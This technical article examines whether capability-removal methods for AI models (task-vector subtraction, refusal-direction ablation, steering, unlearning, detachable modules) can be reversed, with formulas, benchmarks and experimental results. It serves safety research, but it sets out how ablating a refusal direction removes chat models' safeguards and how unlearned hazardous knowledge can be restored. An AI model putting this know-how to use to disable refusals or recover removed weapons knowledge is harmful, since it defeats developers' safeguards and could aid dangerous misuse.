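# Whether tools that remove model capabilities can be run in reverse to restore them

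## What is removed, by which tools, and what running them in reverse means

Capability removal means changing an AI model so that it can no longer do something, or training it so that it never learns to. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn many unintended things from their training text, such as private facts about individuals, copyrighted passages, and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Many removal techniques produce or need a reusable *artifact*, such as a set of numbers to subtract from the model, a detachable part, or a copy saved before the change. Whoever holds the artifact may be able to run the process in reverse and restore the capability. Whether that works depends on the technique and on what "in reverse" means, because people use the phrase for at least three different operations.

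### The parts of a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Billions of numbers called *weights* define the function. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. The function works in stages called *layers*, each of which uses the previous layer's output to compute new numbers, called *activations*. Activations depend on the text and are not kept after the run ends. A change to the weights therefore lasts until someone changes them again, while a change to the activations must be repeated each time the model runs.

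A model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining* on a very large amount of general text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of further training on narrower material, such as examples of helpful answers. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, and a developer who fine-tunes a model usually has one from before and one from after. Some developers release *open-weight* models by publishing a checkpoint, which anyone can download and change. The developer can't recall those copies. Users of a closed model send text to a company's servers and have no access to the weights or activations.

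### The families of removal

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that subtracting a *task vector* from a model's original weights makes the model worse at one task while barely changing its scores on others. The task vector is the model's weights after fine-tuning on that task minus its original weights.

Other techniques work on the activations. Many concepts and behaviours seem to correspond to a *direction*, a line in the space of possible activations along which the concept varies. *Steering* adds or subtracts some amount of a direction while the model runs. *Ablation* deletes the part of the activations or weights that lies along the direction. The term also covers switching off a whole module.

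*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. The developer picks a *forget set*, the data whose influence the training should remove, and usually a *retain set*, on which performance should stay the same. A developer can also filter the training text to keep knowledge out from the start, or confine that knowledge to a separate module that can stay switched off.

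*Refusal removal* targets the habit of declining some requests, which developers train into chat models. Unlike everything above, this habit is a propensity rather than a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. A chat model that declines to explain how a poison works may well have learned how it works. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a direction whose deletion stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

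Deleting the refusal direction exposes capabilities the model already had and creates no new ones, so reversing the deletion restores refusal. The danger with unlearning is that someone will reverse it, but refusal removal is dangerous when used as designed.

### Three meanings of reversal

In the strictest sense, running a tool in reverse means undoing its edit exactly. If a developer subtracts a task vector from a model, anyone who has the edited weights, the vector, and the strength at which it was applied can add it back and recover the original weights, apart from rounding. Someone with the original checkpoint can simply load it. Steering is even easier to undo, since whoever runs the model can stop steering. Some other edits discard information and have no exact inverse.

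A looser meaning is applying the artifact with the opposite sign to any model it fits. Nobody needs to have removed anything from that model first, and the result can go past the starting point. To make GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original. Adding the same vector to the original at full strength gives exactly the toxic copy, which is much more toxic than GPT-2 was to begin with. This kind of reversal requires the artifact and access to the model's weights (or, for a direction, its activations).

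The artifact need not contain the missing knowledge, either. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, made models unlearn facts about invented people. They then extracted a direction from a separate round of unlearning, on different people. Subtracting that direction from the activations restored 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Alibaba's Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma. The direction apparently captured the general shift by which unlearning suppresses answers. To compute it, the researchers used the model from before the unlearning, and an attacker who has that model already has the facts. An attacker would not need that model if someone else had published the direction.

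In the loosest sense, running a removal tool in reverse means regaining the capability by another route, without any artifact from the removal. The main route is *relearning*, which means training the unlearned model further and checking whether the lost capability returns faster than it could be learned from scratch. This requires some data, computing power, and either the model's weights or the developer's fine-tuning service. Sometimes a cleverly worded prompt is enough to recover the capability without further training.

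A model that regains a capability through further training may have learned it anew, since models can learn a great deal they never knew, given enough of the right data. Relearning results should therefore be judged by how much faster the model learns than one that never had the capability. Keeping knowledge out of pretraining seems to make it slower to acquire later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of pretraining made a model over ten times more resistant to acquiring those capabilities by fine-tuning than models given baseline treatments after pretraining.

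### Suppression and erasure

Fast relearning suggests that the removal left something in the model that makes relearning easier. *Suppression* leaves the knowledge in the weights but stops the model from expressing it, while *erasure* removes the knowledge from the weights. The two can look the same from outside because the model fails the questions in both cases.

In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. They list task vectors among the removal methods, and refusal training and the redirection of activations among the suppression methods. They also describe a growing body of research in which methods intended for removal turn out to behave like suppression. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), grades the outcome by who could still recover the knowledge. The lowest grade holds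 only against people who send the model ordinary prompts. At an intermediate grade, the knowledge is weaker but not gone. True forgetting would hold even against someone with full access to the weights, which the survey calls an open challenge.

How complete a removal appears depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to recover the capability. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented an unlearning method and then tried to break it. They trained simple classifiers to predict the forgotten answers from the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts broke the original model within 50 steps but still got gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. They took these results as a sign that the method did more than mask the information.

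Later that year, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used a harsher test, training models further after applying several unlearning methods. For knowledge that came from pretraining, accuracy returned close to its original level with every method, and the paper concludes that most of the information was "hidden, not removed from the weights". The two sets of results are compatible, because a failed recovery attempt shows little more than that the particular attempt didn't work.

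### The quarrel over the word "unlearning"

Given all this, some researchers think the field should stop using the word so freely. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for its older, stricter sense. There, one starts from a training set D and an exactly specified part of it, F. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained from scratch on D without F. (Training involves chance, so the formal definition compares the distributions of models that the two procedures would produce.)

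Much of what language-model papers call unlearning has no forget set F. "Forget how to make bombs", for example, describes a policy, and someone has to decide whether it covers ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues would classify such work as suppression, editing or alignment.

Meeting either the strict goal or the practical one does not guarantee meeting the other. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote. The developer could later make the model refuse to reproduce those solutions while keeping the general skill it gained from them. The strict definition counts that as a failure if a model trained without the solutions would lack the skill. A model retrained without F meets the strict definition, but it may still answer questions about F because the same facts appear elsewhere in the training data. That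 is acceptable when the aim is to honour a request to delete a document. It would be useless for removing weapons knowledge, where a safety team might reasonably care more about whether the capability is gone than about which documents it came from.

Yoon and colleagues admit that retraining a leading model just for comparison is often far too expensive, but they say researchers can use a substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the model saw F, as long as they state it. They also argue that researchers shouldn't use the name of a goal for an easier one just because the original is hard to reach. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers and tied them to explicit guarantees. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They keep the word but distinguish deleting data, suppressing behaviour, editing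 facts and changing the weights to remove knowledge, and they warn that a model's refusal to answer does not by itself show that knowledge has been removed. Most experimental papers still use "unlearning" loosely, for any training meant to make a model forget.

The strict definition matters for reversal whatever one calls things. A model that never saw the data is the natural yardstick for relearning.

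### The tests and the recovered share

Three sets of questions recur in the experiments. Li and colleagues built one of them, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Its questions each have four choices, so random guessing scores 25%. They cover topics close to hazardous knowledge and were chosen so that the test itself reveals little of it. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, which *TULIP* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

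WMDP seems to be a decent proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They note that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also argue that a low score means the model probably lacks the knowledge, but this is a safe inference only if the knowledge has been erased, because a model that suppresses it scores just as low.

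*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests general knowledge with 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing again scores 25%, and the paper estimates expert performance at about 89.8%. Removal experiments usually use MMLU to detect collateral damage, as *ICCU* (2026), another unlearning paper, explains. The average score can hide some of this damage. The method of Li and colleagues lowered the overall MMLU score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, only from 58.5 to 57.0, but it greatly reduced the scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the knowledge they wanted to remove.

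*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning, and training a comparison model without the forgotten authors takes little compute.

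The main score, *forget quality*, comes from that comparison. For each question, researchers compute the probability the model assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios differ from those of the comparison model, and a high p-value means that the test detected no significant difference. This comes close to the strict definition of unlearning, though Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers drop the comparison model and just count wrong answers. The clean design also makes TOFU less realistic. Models learn its facts in one short round of fine-tuning, whereas the knowledge that WMDP tests comes from pretraining, so a result on one may not carry over to the other.

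Scores before and after a reversal are hard to compare across experiments unless one also knows how much the removal took away. The *recovered share* puts them on one scale:

recovered share = (score after recovery − score after removal) ÷ (score before removal − score after removal)

On the biology part of WMDP, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5 to 29.3, a loss of 36.2 points. If a later treatment raised the score to 60.0, it would have regained 30.7 of those points, a recovered share of 85%. A share of zero means the model regained none of the lost points, and a share above 100% means it scored higher than it did before unlearning.

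Published figures do not always use this scale. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* reports a "recovery rate" above 88% for pretrained knowledge, but it divides the unlearned model's accuracy after further training by the original model's accuracy after the same training. On a four-choice test, an unlearned model that was only guessing would score about 25%, which would still be a recovery rate of 38% if the original scored 65.5%. With the Zephyr numbers, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a recovered share of about 78%.

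## Theory: which edits have an exact inverse

An edit has an exact inverse only if different starting weights always lead to different edited weights. If two models would end up with the same weights after the edit, recovering the original requires some other record of it. One can therefore check the formula for each kind of removal to see whether it loses information. Even when it loses none, computing the inverse requires something, such as a vector or a dataset, that the person trying to reverse the removal may not have.

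### Subtracting a task vector

Let θ₀ be the original weights as one long list of numbers. Fine-tuning on a task turns them into θ₀ + τ, where τ is the task vector. A developer who subtracts the vector at strength λ gets

θ' = θ₀ − λτ

Adding λτ to θ' restores θ₀. Adding (1 + λ)τ instead gives θ₀ + τ, the model trained on the task.

Suppose a model has two weights, θ₀ = (2, 1), and the task vector is τ = (1, −1). Subtracting τ at λ = 0.5 gives (1.5, 1.5). Adding 0.5τ to these edited weights restores (2, 1), while adding 1.5τ to them instead gives (3, 0), the weights of the trained expert.

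Ilharco and colleagues pick λ by testing values on held-out data, so it differs from edit to edit, but it is a single number, and someone with the vector could search for it. The expert's checkpoint can be used in place of the vector, because θ₀ = (θ' + λ(θ₀ + τ)) ÷ (1 + λ). In the example, that is ((1.5, 1.5) + 0.5 × (3, 0)) ÷ 1.5 = (2, 1). A developer who deletes the vector but keeps the expert's checkpoint therefore gains very little protection against reversal.

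*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) addresses the case where there is no expert. It starts from a model fine-tuned on wanted and unwanted material together. In each layer, it estimates the part of the weight change that acts on the unwanted inputs and subtracts a multiple of that part. The edit has the same form as before, so adding the same multiple back restores the fine-tuned model exactly. Adding more has uncertain results, because the estimated vector doesn't lead to any model that someone trained.

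Adding a vector back restores the model exactly only if it is the same vector that was subtracted. A full task vector takes as much space to store as another copy of the model, so Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, compress a collection of vectors into a smaller set from which they can rebuild each one approximately. If a developer subtracts the original vector and someone later adds back the rebuilt one, the result differs from θ₀ by λ times the difference between the two vectors.

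If a developer subtracts several task vectors at once, adding back their sum undoes the whole edit. The sum alone isn't enough to restore only one of the capabilities, because many sets of vectors have the same sum. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) addresses the related problem of recovering one expert from a model that combines several. Its method learns a correction for each task, which gives an approximation of the expert.

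### Rounding

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round each weight to the nearest value they can store. This matters because fine-tuning changes are often tiny. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), a learned change to one group of weights had a size of 0.029, but the released weights moved by only 0.010 after rounding to a common 16-bit format. Coarser formats lose more of the change. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) found that when such changes were merged into 4-bit weights, the typical change was 45 to 200 times too small to move a weight to the next storable value. The merged model scored 75.6, about the same as the model without the change (74.0).

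Those experiments added something to a model, but the arithmetic is the same for subtraction. A removal that small would mostly disappear in rounding, so the developer would release a model that still had the capability.

Rounding is much less of an obstacle to reversing the edit. On an evenly spaced grid, it shifts each edited weight by at most half a step. Adding back the exact λτ then gives a value within half a step of the original, and rounding again restores the original (ties aside). Floating-point formats have wider gaps between larger numbers, so a few weights may be slightly off.

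### Ablating a direction

Ablation changes a matrix W, a table of weights inside one layer. Each column of W is a vector that the layer can add to the activations. Let d be the direction to remove, a vector of length 1. The expression dᵀW is then a row of numbers, one for each column, that measures how far the column points along d. Ablation at strength a subtracts that fraction of the component:

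W' = W − a·d·dᵀW

If a is below 1, some of the component survives. Multiplying both sides by dᵀ gives dᵀW' = (1 − a)·dᵀW, so every column has kept the same known fraction of what it had. Scaling up the remainder gives the inverse:

W = W' + (a/(1 − a))·d·dᵀW'

Suppose d = (1, 0) and W has a column (4, 3). Ablation at a = 0.75 leaves (1, 3). The factor a/(1 − a) is 3, so the inverse adds 3 × 1 to the first entry and returns (4, 3).

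*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) uses partial ablation with a different strength in each layer for some of its models. Reversing such an edit requires knowing the direction and the strength used in each layer. It also gets harder as the strength a approaches 1, because the inverse multiplies any rounding error along d by 1/(1 − a), which is a factor of 100 at a = 0.99. An almost complete ablation in a low-precision number format may therefore be irreversible in practice, even though the formula has an inverse.

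At a = 1 the formula would divide by zero. Full ablation turns the column (4, 3) into (0, 3), and it would turn (−7, 3) or (100, 3) into (0, 3) too. Amplifying along d can't restore the first entry, since any multiple of zero is zero. Arditi and colleagues used full ablation to remove refusal, applying it to every matrix that writes to the activations passed from layer to layer. They showed that this has the same effect as deleting the direction from the activations during every run.

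The edit loses little information, though. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and fully ablating one direction destroys 4,096 numbers, one for each column. Someone who saved those numbers as a row before the edit can restore the original matrix with W = W' + d·(saved row). In the example, the saved row is the number 4.

Two differently edited copies of the same model can also be used together to recover what each one lost. If one copy lacks the direction (1, 0) and the other lacks (0, 1), the column is (0, 3) in the first and (4, 0) in the second, and together they determine the original column, (4, 3).

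Some behaviours may involve several directions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) write the general case as h' = (I − P)h. Here h is the activation, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P picks out the part of h in the space spanned by the chosen directions. With k independent directions, the edit discards k numbers from each activation instead of one. Applying the edit again changes nothing, because the part P picks out is already zero.

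### Why adding a constant does not restore what ablation deleted

If deleting a direction removes a behaviour, adding the direction back can produce the behaviour again, but it does so on every input and therefore doesn't restore the original behaviour.

Suppose a model's activations have a component of 5 along the refusal direction for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the component exceeds 3. Full ablation sets both components to 0, so the model refuses nothing. Adding 5 along the direction then raises both to 5, so it refuses everything. No constant can restore the original behaviour, because that behaviour depended on the difference between 5 and 1, and a constant shifts both components equally.

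Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) use this on purpose in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. They delete the component and then set it to a level they choose, so that this level, rather than the request, determines whether the model refuses. A Llama 3 chat model declined to give advice about changing careers at one setting and answered a request it would normally have refused at the other.

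The control wasn't perfect, and they suggest that ablation may not erase all of the model's information about whether to refuse. That seems plausible, since the algebra shows only that this particular component is gone. Harmful and harmless requests presumably differ along many other directions too, so a model could still tell them apart.

Adding a constant can still repair a different kind of damage. Zero isn't necessarily a normal value for the component, so setting it to zero may produce activations that don't normally occur in the model. Marshall and colleagues saw one model produce gibberish after full ablation. When they also added back the component's average value on harmless prompts, the model wrote coherent text again.

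### Steering while the model runs

Steering adds αd to an activation h, giving h' = h + αd, where α sets the strength. Omitting the addition undoes the steering. Omitting an ablation of the activations also undoes it, even at full strength, because the weights still produce the deleted component on every run.

Subtracting αd also cancels the addition, but only at the layer where the vector was added. Later layers are nonlinear, so subtracting αd from their outputs won't reverse the steering's effect on the activations.

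A developer could try to build the steering into the model before releasing it. Glass and colleagues point out that this works for ablation, which multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix that the developer can combine with the existing weights. A constant offset can't be combined with a weight matrix, because it doesn't depend on the layer's input. The developer could add it as a separate term, but then anyone with the weights could remove it.

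### Gradient ascent

Training normally works by *gradient descent*. A loss function L measures how badly the model does on some data, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss fastest. Each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The simplest form of unlearning reverses the sign and climbs, making the model worse on the forget set:

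θ' = θ + η∇L(θ)

A gradient ascent step of size η moves the parameters from θ to θ'. An ordinary training step on the same data generally doesn't reverse this exactly, because it uses the gradient at θ', whereas the ascent step used the gradient at θ.

A model with a single weight θ and loss θ²/2 has gradient θ. If the weight starts at 2 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient ascent moves it to 2.2. One step of gradient descent then subtracts 0.22, leaving it at 1.98. After 100 steps up and 100 down, the weight is about 0.73 rather than 2, and the loss has fallen from 2 to about 0.27, so the model is better at the task than it was before the unlearning.

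Undoing a step exactly means solving θ + η∇L(θ) = θ' for θ. In the example, 1.1θ = 2.2, so θ = 2. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that there is exactly one solution if η is small enough relative to how quickly the gradient can change. The proof is for descent, but it also covers ascent, because climbing L is the same as descending −L. It assumes that the loss is smooth and that one limit on how fast the gradient changes holds everywhere, which real networks satisfy only roughly. The guarantee does not extend to large steps, and *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) shows that, for a simple class of models, such steps are not invertible in general.

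Solving the equation also requires the loss function, and therefore the data. Someone who already has the forget set might prefer to train on it instead.

A single ascent step is a special case because it is equivalent to subtracting a task vector. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) show that if fine-tuning consists of one gradient step on the whole dataset, the task vector is τ = −η∇L(θ₀). Subtracting λτ is then one ascent step of size λη, and anyone who kept the gradient can reverse it exactly without the data. For longer training the equivalence is only approximate, and when steps are small the error grows with the square of the step size. The result doesn't strictly apply to Adam, a common optimizer, though Zhou and colleagues think the intuition carries over.

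Real training also takes many steps, and most optimizers keep running averages of past gradients. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) worked out how to reverse training that uses *momentum*, one such average. They wanted to tune training settings, but the same mathematics applies to unlearning. Their reversal works with perfect arithmetic, but on a real computer it "fails utterly" because each step shrinks the running average and drops its last digits, and running backwards magnifies the errors exponentially.

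The fix was to save the dropped digits. With one typical setting, this takes 0.029 bits per weight per step. After about 1,100 steps, that adds up to 32 bits per weight, as much as a complete copy of the model in a standard format. For longer runs, keeping the old checkpoint is simpler.

Other kinds of records are bulkier or need more planning. A developer could log every update and subtract them later, but *Revisiting the Past* (2025) notes that the log would hold a model-sized vector for every step, far more than the few checkpoints developers usually keep.

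Replaying the training forwards from an older checkpoint needs less storage. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) did this with a model of about 2.8 billion weights and reproduced every weight bit for bit. The replay required the order of the data, the random seeds, the learning rates, the optimizer's internal state, and the same hardware and software. The method generally doesn't work for a model whose developer did not record all this during training. Exactly reversing unlearning by gradient ascent nearly always requires a copy of the model from before the unlearning.

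### Removing a module

If a capability sits in a separate part of the model, removal means taking that part out, and whoever holds a copy can put it back. One common type of module comes from *LoRA* (2021), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

W = W₀ + BA

Subtracting BA from W gives back W₀, and adding it again gives back W. The module can be very small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, B and A together might contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W₀.

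Developers can also skip the addition and keep B and A in a separate file. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) does this for a model with 4-bit weights, partly because merging would have rounded away most of the module's effect. The module takes up 42 megabytes. The base model's file never changes, so developers can remove or restore the module's effect by swapping files.

A module can also be a set of stored data instead of weights. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) trains an image model to look up stored examples in a memory bank, and makes it forget by deleting entries. A backup of those entries is enough to reverse the deletion. If every copy of a module is gone, the base model alone doesn't determine what the module contained.

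Outsiders have sometimes worked out an edit without having the artifact. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) took five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, each with a different LoRA module merged in, and reconstructed the shared original. On a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, images from the reconstruction scored 0.009 against those from the original, while images from a fine-tuned version scored 0.514. If a developer releases several versions of one model, each with its own small removal, outsiders may be able to reconstruct the original in the same way.

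Sometimes the edited model alone contains enough information to reverse an edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tested models in which earlier editing methods had changed 100 facts. The edits had left a strong pattern in the weights, and weakening the right parts of that pattern reversed chosen edits, one at a time or 50 together. The inverse is only approximate, but in most settings the reversed facts were close to those of a reference model.

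### Capabilities can return without the original weights

An exact inverse recovers the original weights, but most people trying to regain a capability wouldn't need that, because many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. In the gradient ascent example, the weight never returned to 2, yet the model ended up better at the task than when it started.

The same thing happens in real models. Glass and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can restore much of the refusal that ablation removed while reversing less than 1% of the weight change. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), neither rewording the questions nor compressing the weights recovered what a model had lost through gradient ascent, but further training did. So the lack of an inverse rules out one way to restore a capability but leaves others open. A removal that does have an inverse may still be hard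 to reverse if nobody kept the vector or the old checkpoint.

The table leaves out the original checkpoint, which reverses every edit in it.

| Edit | Exact inverse | What one must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a task vector, θ' = θ₀ − λτ | Add λτ | The vector (or the expert's checkpoint) and λ |
| Partial ablation of the weights, a < 1 | Add (a/(1 − a))·d·dᵀW' | The direction and the strength used for each matrix |
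| Full ablation of the weights, a = 1 | None from the edited weights alone | The direction and the deleted row dᵀW for each matrix |
| Steering or ablation during the run | Leave the step out | Control over how the model runs |
| Gradient ascent | Solve θ + η∇L(θ) = θ' for each step, if the steps are small enough | The forget set, the loss function and the details of every step |
| Removing a module | Put the module back | A copy of the module and the unchanged base model |

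## Experiments on subtracting and adding weight changes

Researchers have mostly tested subtraction as a way to make models forget and addition as a way to combine skills. Together, the results give a fairly good idea of what someone could do with a vector that a developer had used to remove a capability.

### What subtraction removes

Ilharco and colleagues ran their main test in 2022 on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with written descriptions and can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. For each of eight image tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, they subtracted the task's vector from the original model. They then measured accuracy on that task and, to check for side effects, on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.

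In ViT-L/14, the largest model tested, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell by 45.8 points, from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks by only 3.9 points, so the effect depended on the direction of the change and not just its size. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 3.9%, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

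The subtraction greatly weakened the abilities but didn't eliminate them. An average of 19% is still well above what guessing would produce, since most of these tasks have dozens or hundreds of categories.

The toxicity experiment gave a similar result. In a thousand samples from GPT-2 Large, the toxic share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and worsened ordinary prediction slightly more.

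Side effects can be much worse in other kinds of model. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors to remove individual skills, such as opening a drawer, from a robot-control model with ten skills. At one fixed strength, the subtraction nearly eliminated the target skill in five cases, while the other skills partly survived. Three skills resisted removal. In the remaining two cases, the subtraction ruined every other skill along with the target.

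Wang and colleagues then tuned the strength of the subtraction for the five removable skills and tested the robot from new starting positions. It failed all 20 attempts at each removed skill, but its success rate on other skills also fell, to an average of 52% of normal. When they subtracted three or more vectors at once, the robot failed at everything. They note that a robot has to act correctly many times in a row, so a change that looks harmless in a single prediction can make a whole attempt fail.

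### The expert that comes with the vector

To subtract a skill, a developer normally has to first train a model to be better at it. The fine-tuned copies of ViT-L/14 averaged 94.0% on their tasks, compared with 64.8% for the original. The copy of GPT-2 Large that supplied the toxicity vector produced toxic text 57% of the time.

Language-model unlearning uses the same method. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model on the forget set until it overfits, which produces a "reinforced model", and then subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model. A developer who removed hazardous knowledge this way would, at least for a while, have a model with more of that knowledge than the original. If the developer saved a checkpoint of that model, anyone who obtained it would have the hazardous knowledge without needing to reverse the unlearning.

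Some refinements use many such experts. Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found in *NegMerge* that accuracy on the forget set could vary by up to 15 points depending on the fine-tuning settings. They combine all 10 to 30 fine-tuned models instead of choosing the best one. Their method averages the changes only for weights that every model moved in the same direction, so the final vector changes just 5–10% of the weights. The developer can delete each model after using it to update a running record. Kim and colleagues also point out that the usual search for good settings trains about as many models.

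*CATA* (2026) deals with deletion requests that arrive one after another. Forgotten knowledge can re-emerge after later requests, so the method stores all earlier forget vectors and recombines them each time. This may well make the forgetting more durable, but it requires the developer to keep an archive of vectors for everything they have deleted.

Unmerge, the September 2026 method that estimates the unwanted part of a model's existing weight change, needs no separate expert. Tang and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with 100 categories, removing groups of five related categories, such as trees. With a pretrained starting model, their best variant cut accuracy on the removed categories to 0.1% and scored 79.3% on held-out test images, close to the 80.5% of a model retrained without those categories. Subtracting an ordinary task vector left 2.3% accuracy on the removed categories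 and lowered test accuracy to 72.8%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a vector from fine-tuning on the forget set also contains changes that the remaining categories depend on.

The results for language models are only preliminary. On TOFU, a Llama model with 3 billion weights reached a forget quality of 0.13, meaning it did not differ significantly from a model never trained on the forgotten authors. The best of the rival methods run at default settings scored 0.09.

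Unmerge removes what the examples to be forgotten have in common. When Tang and colleagues used it to forget half the pictures of each kind of tree, accuracy fell about equally on those pictures and the other half. When they chose pictures at random, it had almost no effect. Unmerge is therefore a poor tool for deleting individual records, but it may suit a developer who wants to remove a whole subject.

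Without an expert model, there is one fewer dangerous checkpoint, but anyone with either the pre-edit model or the estimated vector can still reverse the edit. The vector is smaller than a full task vector because it uses only a few directions in each layer.

### Adding the vector

Ilharco and colleagues also added vectors to the original CLIP. Adding two at once produced a single model that averaged 98.9% of the performance of two separate specialist models. Adding all eight produced one that averaged 91.2%. At least for these tasks, then, adding the vectors can improve performance, just as subtracting them can reduce it.

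Adding enough of the vector back to the edited model would give it the expert's weights, and so the same answers as the expert. For ViT-L/14, accuracy would rise from 19.0% to 94.0%, a recovered share of 164%. Ilharco and colleagues didn't run this test, but they did measure the expert's accuracy, which is the source of the 94.0% figure.

People can add vectors that someone else made. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 checkpoints on a public model-sharing site that were compatible with T5, a Google language model. They tried adding the corresponding vectors to their own fine-tuned versions of T5 and kept whichever worked best for each of four tasks. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain from a large search, but one that required no further training.

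Adding and subtracting vectors can also approximate a vector for a task without labelled examples of that task. Researchers built one for judging whether Yelp reviews were positive by taking the vector for judging Amazon reviews, adding a vector from unlabelled Yelp text and subtracting one from unlabelled Amazon text. With the middle-sized T5 model, this scored 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for the Amazon vector alone and 93.4% for training on labelled Yelp reviews. The two tasks are nearly the same, so the result is little evidence about whether anyone could build a vector for a capability that has no closely related task.

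Vectors that are better for removing a skill may also be better for restoring it. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) changes the fine-tuning so that vectors for different tasks overlap less. With ViT-L/14, this lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks by 10.18 points more than one existing method did. A vector that contains little besides the unwanted skill would presumably also make it easier to add that skill to another copy of the model.

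When Wang and colleagues added several skill vectors at high strength to their unedited robot model, it stopped working altogether. That model already had the skills, so this wasn't a test of restoration. Adding back more than they had subtracted would be risky, as with Unmerge, because they computed each vector from a single-skill expert but subtracted it from a model trained on all ten skills.

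Researchers do not seem to have published a test of subtracting a vector for hazardous knowledge from a model and then adding it back. Recent recovery experiments use other methods. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), for instance, starts with models whose WMDP scores had dropped to about 40% after unlearning and tries steering and a short round of further training. Every model regained some of the knowledge when the intervention was strong enough.

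The claim that adding a hazardous-knowledge vector back would restore the knowledge therefore rests on algebra. The algebra is sufficient if the same vector is added to the same edited model, whatever the subject of the questions. It doesn't determine how well the vector would work if the developer had trained the model further after the subtraction, or if an outsider had only an approximate copy of the vector. An experiment could test either case.

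### Reversing edits to single facts

All of these results require the vector or a checkpoint from which someone can compute it. But for edits to single facts, researchers have inferred enough about the change from the edited model alone.

*Knowledge editing* updates one fact at a time, such as who is chancellor of Germany, without retraining the model. Many editing methods calculate a small change to one or a few of the model's matrices that makes it give the new answer. People can also misuse these methods to plant falsehoods. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted to repair tampered models without having the original weights or knowing which fact had changed.

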